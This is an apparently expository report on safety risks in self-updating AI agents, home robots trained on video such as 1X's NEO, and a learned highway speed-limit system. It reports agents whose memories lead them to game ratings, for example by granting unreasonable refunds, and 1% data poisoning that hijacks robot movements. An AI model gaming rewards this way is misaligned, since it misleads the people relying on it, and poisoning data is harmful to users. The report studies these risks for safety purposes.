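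The result for changes to a model's weights matters most for the robot fleets, because their policies changed with every update. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. But they tested language and computer-use models, and a network that outputs arm movements may behave differently.

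Safety declined gradually when an agent's weights changed, but with memory it could collapse after a single event. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. A household robot praised for finishing quickly might learn a similar shortcut overnight, so a monthly safety test could come weeks too late.

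Shao and colleagues partly restored the coding agent's refusals by telling it to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision each time. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Ordinary skills can suffer as well. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found forgetting through all four of these routes.

### Newer models and real homes

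The models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, some of which have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated one of Shao and colleagues' memory tests on 11 models, using 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The stored experiences rewarded shortcuts. With them in memory, GPT-5.2's share of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance.

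Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to reason at length before answering, gave no unsafe responses in the 40 office test cases, but the same model became less safe in the simulated home. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a good result from an office test to show that a household product is safe.

Harmless practice has also affected newer models on tasks outside the home. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use, with GPT-5.2 among the models. The agents' scores for qualities such as safety, privacy and truthfulness generally declined, though in some areas they only fluctuated. Incorrect feedback did not cause the declines, because the agents were told accurately whether each answer was right.

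Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report some contrary evidence in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a study of computer agents that save procedures as reusable skills. After purely harmless practice, an average of 1.5% of later ordinary tasks ended in harm, compared with 13.1% after practice that included malicious tasks. The 1.5% figure may not hold everywhere, because in two setups they examined more closely, the rate was 16.0% without any malicious practice.

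The low average is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, because their agents faced dangerous instructions while these agents faced ordinary ones. A robot that has practised only harmless chores might keep doing them safely but become more likely to obey a child who asks for something dangerous. The household would not notice the change until that happened, so any check of an update would have to include dangerous requests.

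Developers have good reasons to keep giving agents memory. *Hippo* (2026) describes a method for choosing which experiences an agent should keep, and the method improved results even with GPT-5.6. The paper also found that storing everything without sorting it could eventually leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Similar designs are appearing for robots. *Learning to Live* (2026) proposes a robot that keeps long-term records of people, places and objects and develops new skills when its existing ones fail.

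Apparently no one has published a test of whether a physical robot loses safe habits in this way. A real robot might do less harm than the simulated ones, because it could drop the candle or have a safety guard that stops it. It could also do harm that the simulation misses. For example, the simulator behind SafeAgentBench cannot represent a wet object, so if an agent plans to pour water over an alarm clock and then switch the clock on, a judge can assess only the written plan.

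## Training robots on unlabelled internet video

Internet video offers robot makers far more examples than their own machines could record. *Learning by watching human videos* (2026), from Skild AI, which builds control models for robots, argues that teleoperation alone can't supply enough variety because it works only where a robot is already installed. But a clip of someone watering a plant contains no motor commands, so a robot can't copy it directly. Developers work around this with two networks. One predicts how a scene will look next, and the other estimates which movements would produce that change.

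Training on internet video is unsupervised learning in the sense used here because nobody has to label or approve the individual clips, although people still choose the tasks and record some robot demonstrations. Most of this training happens before a robot reaches its owner, and a company can repeat it for each new release.

### How DreamGen fills in the missing actions

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, trained a humanoid robot to perform 22 new behaviours, such as pouring water and ironing a shirt. The only task they had teleoperated it to do was picking things up and putting them down. The method works as follows:

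1. **Predict the next frames.** A video model called WAN2.1 learned from internet video to take a picture and a written description and generate the frames that should follow. The real frames of each clip served as the correct answers.
2. **Adapt the model to the robot.** The researchers trained it further on 2,884 pick-and-place recordings, which taught it how this robot looks and moves. They trained only a small set of added weights, to limit forgetting of what it had learned from the internet.
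3. **Generate new videos.** They photographed a scene and wrote an instruction, and the model produced a video of the robot carrying it out.
4. **Infer the actions.** A second network, an inverse dynamics model, compares two frames and estimates the movements that led from one to the other. It learned to do this from real recordings that included the robot's movements.
5. **Train the policy.** The policy trains on the generated videos and estimated movements as if a person had demonstrated the task.

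In the last step, the policy trains on generated videos rather than internet clips, so what the video model learned online reaches the robot indirectly. The robot may also get internet knowledge from its starting model. The researchers started from GR00T N1, an existing vision-language-action model, and developers usually build such models on networks already trained on internet data.

Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours in a familiar setting and trained the policy only on these videos. The average success rate was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained only on picking and placing. The 11.2% is partly due to partial credit on some tasks, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task. In unfamiliar settings, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

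These results are impressive for tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot, but it still failed more often than it succeeded. Success rates ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 15% for lighting a candle and 10% for closing a lunchbox.

### DreamDojo and 44,000 hours of human activity

An inverse dynamics model trained on one robot can't readily interpret a human hand. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore needed another method in *DreamDojo*, where they trained a prediction model on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people at work and at home. Most of this footage was crowdsourced, not scraped from websites. But DreamDojo builds on Cosmos-Predict2.5, which NVIDIA had already trained on video from private collections and open internet platforms (*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, 2025).

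Gao and colleagues had a network develop its own code for movement. One half of the network, the encoder, looks at two consecutive frames and produces just 32 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives the first frame and those numbers, and has to redraw the second frame. Training reduces the following total:

error in the redrawn frame + β × penalty on the 32 numbers

The penalty keeps the numbers close to a simple standard pattern, and the researchers set its strength, β, to one millionth. Thirty-two numbers are too few to describe a whole kitchen, but the decoder also receives the first frame, which already shows the kitchen, so the numbers mostly record what moved. Gao and colleagues call these numbers latent actions, and a human hand and a robot gripper making the same movement tend to get similar ones. Final training on a particular robot's recordings teaches the model to respond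 to that robot's real commands.

In two tests with unfamiliar objects, latent actions improved image accuracy 88% and 75% as much as recording people's hand movements with special equipment did. The improvements were small, at about half a decibel or less on scores of around 20.

Developers can use DreamDojo to compare policies without running a robot. Across 20 fruit-packing scenes, the success rates it predicted for different versions of a policy had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were often too high, which Gao and colleagues attribute to difficulty in generating subtle failures. These overestimates make the model a poor guide to whether a policy is safe enough.

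### A home robot that acts on generated video

1X (2026), which makes a home robot called NEO, uses generated video to control the robot directly. A video model takes a picture from NEO's camera and an instruction from the user, then generates five seconds of video showing NEO doing the task. An inverse dynamics model converts the video into movements, and NEO carries them out.

Generating the video takes 11 seconds and extracting the movements takes another second. NEO therefore starts moving based on a picture about 12 seconds old. A toddler could enter the room in that time, so a separate safety guard would have to stop the robot.

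All three systems combine a large amount of general video with much less robot data.

| System | General video | First-person video of people | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGen | Internet video, through WAN2.1 | None added | 2,884 demonstrations |
| DreamDojo | 35 million hours before filtering, through Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 44,711 hours | A smaller set for each robot |
| 1X's NEO | "Web-scale", amount not stated | 900 hours | 70 hours for the video model and 400 for inferring movements |

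In a press release, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, called the system "the starting point of NEO's ability to teach itself to master nearly anything". In the company's own tests, however, NEO pulled a tissue from a box 30% of the time when it used one generated video, and 45% of the time when it used the best of eight. Some of the generated videos showed it picking up the whole box instead. NEO also had difficulty pouring and drawing.

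About 98.5% of the robot recordings 1X used to adapt its video model showed picking and placing. NEO also attempted tasks that were not in those recordings and involved interacting with people, and 1X infers that this ability came from video of humans. If so, some of the robot's behaviour around people comes from footage that nobody had selected for safety. 1X can also use recordings from NEOs already in use, including in customers' homes.

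### What nobody checks at this scale

For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of video into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 200 million. Its filters removed cartoons, video games, and clips with poor image quality, too much overlaid text or awkward editing. NVIDIA used a vision-language model to detect other defects, and a model also wrote the captions. NVIDIA describes no filter that checks whether the people in a clip were acting safely, so a clip of someone reaching across a lit hob without getting burned could be kept.

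Dangerous footage can still be useful for prediction. NVIDIA collected videos of events such as glass shattering so that its model would learn how they unfold. The risk arises when a model trained on such footage is also used to suggest how a robot should move. In DreamGen, the researchers chose the tasks, including lighting a candle, but the video model determined how the robot would do them.

**Physical accuracy of predictions and inferred actions**

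In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained prediction models on up to 30,000 hours of first-person video from 14,019 people. They then measured how closely the predicted outlines of hands and objects matched the real ones in 150 new clips. In one example, a model predicted the hands folding a sheet of paper almost exactly but got the paper's shape wrong.

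When the model also received a moving skeleton of the person's arms and hands, a hundredfold increase in data raised the object score by only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues extrapolate the trend and estimate that more data of this kind would raise the hand score to 86% of the highest measurable score, but the object score to only 63%. A change in the training method raised the object score from 0.527 to 0.546. Other developers report training on 200,000 or even a million hours of footage, but if the trend holds, more footage alone will not close the gap between hands and objects.

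Training robots on video is difficult partly because a hand often hides the point where it touches an object, and video never shows force. A gentle grip on a glass can look much like one that is about to break it, so an inverse dynamics model may infer the right hand position but the wrong pressure. 1X found a related problem with distance. Its robot NEO sometimes reached too far or not far enough, even though the generated video showed it succeeding.

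In November 2025, the owners of three YouTube channels sued NVIDIA, alleging that it had bypassed YouTube's protections and copied millions of videos to train its Cosmos models (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI*, 2025). NVIDIA argues that the law they sued under does not forbid bypassing measures that prevent copying (Kim, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*, 2026). In July 2026, the judge questioned whether the case was really a copyright dispute (Miller, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*, 2026). Another judge has allowed a similar case against Runway AI, a video-generation company, to proceed (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

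All of these claims come from people who post videos. A child who appears in a relative's video has a different interest and would probably have to rely on privacy law.

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data so that a model later misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to redirect whole sequences of robot movements, while performance on ordinary tasks held up. A check on model updates that measured only success on ordinary tasks could miss such a change. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), which examines open-source robotics, warns that a single malicious contributor can contaminate a shared dataset and that existing defences are insufficient.

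Both papers focus on data that people supply for training robots. A misleading clip on a video site would have to get through the filters, and its effect would have to carry through the video model and the inference of actions. It would be one clip among millions, since 1% of NVIDIA's final collection is 2 million clips. The smaller robot datasets seem more vulnerable. One per cent of DreamGen's pick-and-place recordings is about 29, and 1% of the 70 hours that 1X used to adapt its video model is 42 minutes. The 1% result may not apply to those systems, but developers have good reason to check their smallest datasets most carefully.

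### Filters, records and fixed limits

Developers have tested filtering mainly as a way to improve performance, as in 1X's best-of-eight test. 1X also found that NEO almost never succeeded when it acted on a visibly bad video. Jang and colleagues found that video models with higher scores for following instructions and obeying physics tended to produce better robot policies. None of these tests measured whether filtering prevented injuries or damage.

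Screening 200 million clips for unsafe behaviour would require another model, and removing every accident would leave the prediction model with less to learn from. Checking the generated demonstrations is more practical. Jang and colleagues used 700 of them in the familiar setting, 50 for each of 14 behaviours, which a few people could watch. Reviewers at 1X already accept or reject sample videos based on plausibility, task completion and fit with NEO's body. They could also check whether the movement would endanger someone nearby.

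Filtering training videos before release misses anything a user supplies later. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, reports Skild AI's claim that its robots can follow what a person does in a single video added to the prompt. A user could therefore show a robot an unsafe technique that never went through a training filter.

A provenance record lists where a clip came from, who gave permission for its use and which models trained on it. Without one, even the people who made the videos may struggle to prove that a company used them. Amazon has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by YouTubers, arguing that they had not linked the company to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

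Records are easier to keep for commissioned footage. *Project Go-Big* describes how Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, is building its own dataset with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. But a landlord's permission doesn't show that the tenants agreed.

If a contributor turns out to be malicious, good provenance records would let a company find that person's clips and every model trained on them. Deleting the clips would not undo what a model had learned, so the company would also need to retrain it or roll it back. The company also could not tell from the records whether a filmed act was safe. None of the studies discussed here tested whether provenance records reduce poisoning or physical harm.

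A third safeguard is a rule that internet data may shape what a robot recognises and predicts, but not its safety limits. For instance, video could help a robot recognise a wet floor, but could not raise its maximum speed near people. In DreamGen and 1X's system, generated video already determines how the robot moves as well. For such robots, the rule would have to allow the video model to suggest movements that a fixed safety guard could block.

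The guard should depend as little as possible on the same video-trained model. If it slows the robot only when that model recognises a child, a child the model misses has no protection. A limit on gripping force can instead use a sensor in the robot's hand.

The rule remains largely untested. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping every update within a set of permitted states, but they found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical abilities. SafeAdapt enforced a similar restriction only in simple simulated grids. Nguyen and colleagues also found that developers are gradually shifting the verification of updates from people to prediction models. DreamDojo's inflated success rates are a reason not to rely on such a model alone. A direct test would compare two versions of a robot under the same guard, one trained with internet video and one without, and count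 how often the guard intervened and how often it failed to prevent harm.

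## The 1X NEO, a home robot trained on its customers' homes

1X plans to improve NEO, its humanoid household robot, with recordings from its customers' homes. NEO is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kg and runs for about four hours on a charge. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Børnich, the chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

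### Orders, deliveries and unaided work

By early November 2026, there was still no sign that a paying customer had received a NEO. In late August, *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reported that 1X had taken more than 10,000 pre-orders in the first week of sales but had not delivered any robots. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming". 1X's target for deliveries was the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

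Some NEOs are in use elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that new robots went first to the company's laboratory and its internal home-testing programme. *1X*, an investor's profile (Segal, 2025), mentions "initial consumer deployments", but the only home users it describes are 1X's own people and early testers. Much of the training data so far came from EVE, an older wheeled 1X robot that worked in homes and offices.

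1X says that from the first day, NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. The company's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book an "Expert Mode" session, in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely.

It is hard to judge how often owners will need that employee. In October 2025, Fortune reported that an operator controlled all of NEO's movements. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggested that NEO probably couldn't do any task longer than 30 seconds by itself. In February, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) found that NEO still needed help. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) praised its new hands but not its autonomy. In 1X's own tests of video-based control, NEO pulled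 a tissue from a box in fewer than half of its attempts.

Robots made by Figure, a competitor of 1X, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, at jobs such as folding towels and making beds, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). If NEO did equally well, its owner would need to finish the job, or call an operator, nearly half the time.

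### From the camera to a software update

Suppose an owner books an Expert to teach NEO to fold towels. The robot's two fisheye cameras each take 8.85-megapixel pictures up to 90 times a second, for a total of up to about 1.6 billion pixels a second before compression. Because fisheye lenses have a very wide view, the recording will show anyone sitting nearby as well as the towels. Four microphones pick up the conversation.

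The robot sends picture and sound over the home's internet connection or a mobile network to an employee in the United States, who wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms. Børnich argued that this was safer than hiring a cleaner because 1X monitors its operators. Monitoring probably deters misconduct, but a supervisor may also see the room as a result.

The least documented stage is what 1X does with robot recordings after collecting them. Its published terms do not specify where the company stores them, how long it keeps them or whether outside contractors label them.

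Training NEO's policy to copy the operator is supervised learning. Segal describes one such policy, Redwood, as a network of 160 million weights that runs on the robot and learns from both failed and successful demonstrations. The same footage can train 1X's video-prediction model without labels. The company also uses a prediction model to test new policies in simulated scenes, though objects sometimes change shape or vanish.

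The new version then reaches other robots as a software update. Training on one family's towels can therefore affect how NEO moves in a stranger's kitchen. 1X has not described who must approve an update or what would lead the company to roll one back.

NEO may also change in two other ways within a single home. It keeps a memory of its conversations so that it can adapt its responses, and the product page describes its calibration as continuous and AI-based. Keeping recordings out of 1X's training would not necessarily prevent either change.

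### What the owner can control

An operator can't take over NEO without the owner's approval, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*, and the robot's "ear rings" change colour while an operator is active. Owners can also set the hours when operators may connect, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*.

The Robot Report describes the no-go areas as places where NEO will never go. Ynetnews and Unpublished describe them as places where an operator can't send it, which would leave the robot free to enter a bathroom on its own. Under either version, the restriction applies to where NEO walks, so a robot in the hallway can still film through an open bedroom door.

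1X also promises to blur people so that operators can't see them. This doesn't hide voices, or a letter or a box of pills on the table. If the robot blurs each picture before sending it, a leak from 1X's servers would expose much less than if the servers store the original and blur only the operator's view. It isn't clear from these reports which method 1X uses.

The last control lets owners refuse to have their data used for training. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's FAQ, in which the company promises not to sell the data or build a profile of the customer, and says that anyone who doesn't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". Owners who want to keep footage out of training have to opt out before it is used, because deleting it later does not undo the training.

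### Was data sharing a condition of purchase?

Early reports differed on how strictly 1X would require buyers to share data from their homes. The Jerusalem Post wrote that anyone who pre-ordered would be asked to let operators look into the home so that 1X could collect training data. Børnich spoke of buyers accepting a "social contract". The promise of an opt-out suggests a less strict arrangement.

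The pre-order documents contain no such condition. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit, listed as $200 on the product page, only buys a place on a waiting list. When a robot becomes available, the customer must accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase. Any duty to share recordings would probably appear there. A customer who dislikes the terms can get the deposit back until 14 days after the invitation to buy.

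1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers names, payments, cookies and job applications but never mentions video from a robot. It allows 1X to analyse how people use its website, which does not amount to permission to train on footage of their living rooms. The opt-out it describes is for marketing messages. So the promise not to sell household data rests on a FAQ answer, which is easier to change than a contract.

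A buyer should also look for two clauses from this notice in the final terms. One lets 1X change the notice at any time and announce a material change by posting a new date on the website. The other lets it transfer personal information if somebody buys the company. In August 2026, The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported negotiations over such a purchase, which valued 1X at about $6 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had already led a funding round for Skild AI, which could obviously use recordings of housework.

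Opting out may also be more limited than it seems. An owner who refuses to let 1X train on a recording may still need an operator to watch live while the robot does the laundry. An owner who refused both could use NEO only for chores it can do alone.

### The people who never agreed

All of these choices belong to the owner. NEO will record other people too, and some of them have little power to object.

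Opening the door to guests is one of NEO's first-day tasks, so a guest may be on camera before anyone has explained the robot to them. The coloured rings on its ears help only people who know what the colours mean. They show when an operator is connected, but not whether the robot is storing video while it works alone.

Children can't meaningfully agree to years of recording at home, and their parents may be thinking mainly about getting help with housework. 1X's privacy notice has a section on children, but it covers the website, which the company says is not directed at them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a robot in a family home, where children will be in view every day.

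Care workers are perhaps in the most awkward position, because a carer who objects to the robot may lose the job. The person receiving care may be undressed, or may have dementia, while a son or daughter in another city has the app. That relative may also be watching, since 1X advertises that owners can monitor and steer NEO from anywhere in the world. The owner's consent does not protect the carer or the person receiving care from being watched by the owner.

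Some remedies are fairly simple. 1X could make training opt-in, so that people without the app get the more private setting by default. A guest mode could let the robot see well enough to walk safely without storing anything. 1X could also let visitors request deletion without going through the owner, although blurring makes this harder because 1X would have to find the visitor in footage where software has hidden every face. European law gives some of these people rights of their own, but they can do little with those rights if they don't know that a recording exists.

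### What robot vacuum cleaners have already exposed

Robot vacuum cleaners have carried cameras around homes for years, and three incidents show different ways in which the pictures can get out.

**iRobot.** In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 screenshots from test versions of the Roomba. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent footage to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and contract workers in Venezuela had shared the images in private online groups. iRobot replied that the pictures came from modified development robots, not products on sale, and that the testers had signed agreements. It had made the testers responsible for keeping anything sensitive, including children, away from the robot. The company promised to end its relationship with the supplier responsible. Several testers later told Guo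 that they felt misled.

This is the closest precedent for NEO because the leak came through the training process. Owner approval would not have prevented it, but blurring the images on the robot before upload might have.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several American cities. They could steer the machines, watch through the cameras and talk through the speakers, and in one Minnesota home they shouted racist abuse in front of the family. Australia's ABC investigated the attacks that October and reported that the PIN meant to protect the video feed could be bypassed, because only the phone app checked it. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services and promised a security update. The ABC also found that the company was training AI models on photographs, video and voice recordings from customers who joined a "product improvement" programme, and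 that when the app invited customers to join, it did not tell them what data the programme would collect.

In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal was trying to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller when he found that his login details worked on other people's machines. He could access live video, sound and floor plans from roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI's servers had checked that he was a customer but not which robot was his. The company issued two fixes that month and said it had already discovered the problem in January.

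A better password or more careful settings would not have protected the DJI owners. For NEO, the comparable question is whether 1X's servers and the robot both enforce the owner's approval, or whether the app only displays it. An intruder who got past the approval step could see where the keys are, as with a vacuum cleaner, and could also use NEO's hands to open the front door.

### Falls, force, heat and sharp objects

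NEO's data controls do nothing to reduce its physical risks. Those risks are immediate and local, while a recording can harm someone years later and in another country.

Any robot on two legs can fall. For a rough idea of the impact, treat NEO as a stiff, uniform pole that topples from standing:

speed of the top at the floor = √(3 × gravity × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.68) ≈ 7 metres per second

That is about 25 km/h. The figure is only a guide, since a real humanoid bends and may catch itself, but 30 kg is more than twice the weight of a typical toddler. An emergency stop is also more complicated than on a vacuum cleaner, because cutting power to the legs may make the robot fall.

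1X gives one measure of how hard the robot can hit, a head injury criterion below 250. The criterion comes from car-crash testing:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

Duration is in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity, and testers use whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest result. For example, an average of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives a score of 250. American crash rules allow an adult male dummy up to 700 over a stretch that long, so 250 is somewhat reassuring. But the product page does not specify the speed of the impact, which part of the robot struck the head, or whether the head was a child's. The criterion also does not measure cuts, burns or crushed fingers. The pre-order terms describe the site's specifications as a general illustration, not a warranty.

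The page lists speeds of 1.4 metres per second for walking, 6.2 for running and 8 for the hands. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so NEO carries almost 20 times as much energy at a run as at a walk. Merritt describes the robot as slow-moving. If the hardware can go much faster, software presumably keeps it slow.

Grip is difficult for a different reason. NEO can lift 70 kg, so it is strong enough to hurt a person's hand. Its newer hands have touch sensors and force control, but the sensors only measure pressure, and software still has to loosen the fingers.

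When NEO carries something hot or sharp, most of the danger comes from that object. Padding on the robot's arm will not protect a child who walks into a pan of boiling water it is holding.

### Which protections survive a bad update

An update trained on hurried chores might make NEO move faster and take less account of people nearby. Its weight and padding would stay the same, but anything that depends on the policy's decisions could suddenly get worse.

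| Danger | Protection in the hardware | What still depends on software |
|---|---|---|
| Falling on someone | Low weight, soft polymer lattice around the body | Balance, keeping clear of stairs and small children |
| Blow from an arm | Light, tendon-driven limbs and padding | Speed, noticing that someone is there |
| Fingers caught in a joint | Covers over the joints | Little |
| Crushing grip | Joints that a person can push back, to some extent | Force limits, response to the touch sensors |
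| Burns and scalds | None for objects it carries | Which objects it picks up, and where it takes them |
| Cuts | None for objects it carries | The same choices, plus the speed of the hand |

The hardware protects best against ordinary bumps and least in the kitchen. A safety guard could fill part of the gap, such as a separate motor controller that caps speed and grip force whatever the policy's commands. 1X could leave that controller unchanged when it updates everything else. A ban on knives is harder to build into a separate controller, because a camera and a trained network have to recognise the knife first.

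Pushable joints also offer limited protection. They help when a motor is idle or pushing gently, but if an update makes the motor push hard, it will resist the person too.

### What the safety standards cover

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that work close to people at home. It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots that fetch and handle objects. A manufacturer must list the hazards, remove what it can through design, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. The hazards include batteries, hot surfaces, loss of balance, collisions and wrong autonomous decisions. The robot must be designed so that a wrong decision does not create an unacceptable risk. This requirement suits a learned policy well in principle, but the 2014 text predates robots whose policies change every few weeks. ISO's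 revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general.

UL 3300 is a US and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and businesses. It covers fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. The fire tests matter for NEO because it brings an 842-watt-hour battery into the home, larger than the batteries in many electric bicycles.

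Neither standard was written mainly for robots that fall over when their motors stop. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, on machines that must actively balance, but it covers industrial robots. 1X's published specifications for NEO don't mention any of the three.

To certify a robot, a test laboratory examines a particular design, so whether an update would require new tests depends on how the robot limits its force and speed. If a fixed controller enforces the limits, 1X can retrain the policy without changing what the laboratory relied on. But if the policy has learned to stay within them, the laboratory would have to test each new version again.

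## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning began setting the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24, between Nashville and Murfreesboro. This is the most congested highway in Tennessee and has one of the state's highest crash rates, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). The policy makes a new decision for each sign every 30 seconds, or more than 190,000 decisions a day, and nobody approves them individually. Fixed rules replace any limit that the state does not allow, much as a separate motor controller could cap the force of a home robot.

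The signs warn drivers about slow traffic ahead. A driver who reaches the end of a queue at 70 mph may not be able to stop in time, but will probably have slowed down after passing signs showing 60, 50 and 40. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University trained the policy that sets the speed limits and put it into use on the interstate.

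### What the policy senses and what training rewarded

Every sign runs the same policy, which receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed near the sign;
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that vehicles fill the sensor's detection zone;
- the speed near the next sign upstream, which drivers pass just before this one;
- the occupancy there;
- the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream.

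Roadside radar supplies the speeds and occupancies, averaged across all lanes over 90 seconds. The policy has no direct information about traffic farther away. The software therefore starts with the sign farthest downstream and works upstream, so a lower limit at one sign can affect the choice at the next sign upstream.

For each sign, the policy chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Training scored each choice with a weighted sum:

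reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability part penalises high limits in congested traffic. The safety part rewards lowering the limit smoothly from sign to sign before the end of a queue, and the mobility part rewards high limits when traffic is light enough. *MARVEL*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), gives the full formulas and weights. None of the three parts counts crashes. The policy learned to produce a pattern of limits that its designers expected to make crashes less likely.

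### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues worked in four stages.

The researchers trained the policy in simulation, on a seven-mile model of the highway with eight signs and a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy enough in the first hour to create a queue, and they then halved the flow so that the queue would clear. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each of those drivers would also slow the cars behind. They then tested the policy on a model of all 34 westbound signs. Simulations of a forerunner, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, had shown a trade-off: in one scenario, speed variation fell by 30.8% but delay rose by 6.5%.

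**Adding safety guards.** The researchers took the trained policy and surrounded it with rules that reflect national standards and the state's own requirements.

From January 2024 until the launch, the policy ran in parallel with an older program, which controlled the signs using hand-written rules. The policy received live data from the road and calculated limits that no driver saw. When the researchers were dissatisfied with its behaviour, they changed the guards. This kind of test puts nobody at risk, but it can't show how drivers would react to the new limits.

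**Control.** On 8 March, the policy took over the signs. The state's traffic-management software checks its limits once more before posting them.

Later versions go through a similar process. Each one runs on live data for about a month without controlling anything, then has to pass a checklist of tests with the state's software. The team had made 16 releases by December 2024, covering new functions and data feeds as well as changes to the speed-limit program.

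### The four rules and their formulas

**The 10 mph step limit.** Where signs warn of a slowdown, the US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. Before the policy chooses, the software removes every option for which

limit at this sign > limit at the next sign downstream + 10

This technique, called action masking, prevents the policy from choosing a forbidden limit, whereas the other three rules correct a limit after the policy has chosen it. Nothing restricts how much the limit can rise where traffic speeds up again.

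**Matching measured speed.** The state wants limits close to the actual traffic speed so that drivers can make sense of them. This guard acts only when the policy chooses 30 or 70, where a large mismatch is most likely. If f(v) is the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, then:

- if the policy chooses 30, limit = the lower of f(v) and (next limit downstream + 10);
- if it chooses 70 in dense traffic, limit = f(v);
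- otherwise, limit = the policy's choice.

The guard also keeps the result between 30 and 70.

**The legal maximum.** Some parts of the road have a maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set their own maximum during roadworks. The rule is:

new limit = the lower of the current limit and the legal maximum

**Isolated high values.** If one sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it, drivers might speed up only to brake again. The software therefore sets

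new limit = the higher of the two neighbouring limits

The table shows all four rules applied to an invented row of signs, listed in the order a driver passes them. The legal maximum is 55 mph at sign F and 70 mph elsewhere, and traffic at F is dense.

| Sign | Traffic speed | Policy's first choice | After step limit | After speed matching | After legal maximum | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
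| A | 61 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 47 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 34 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 52 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

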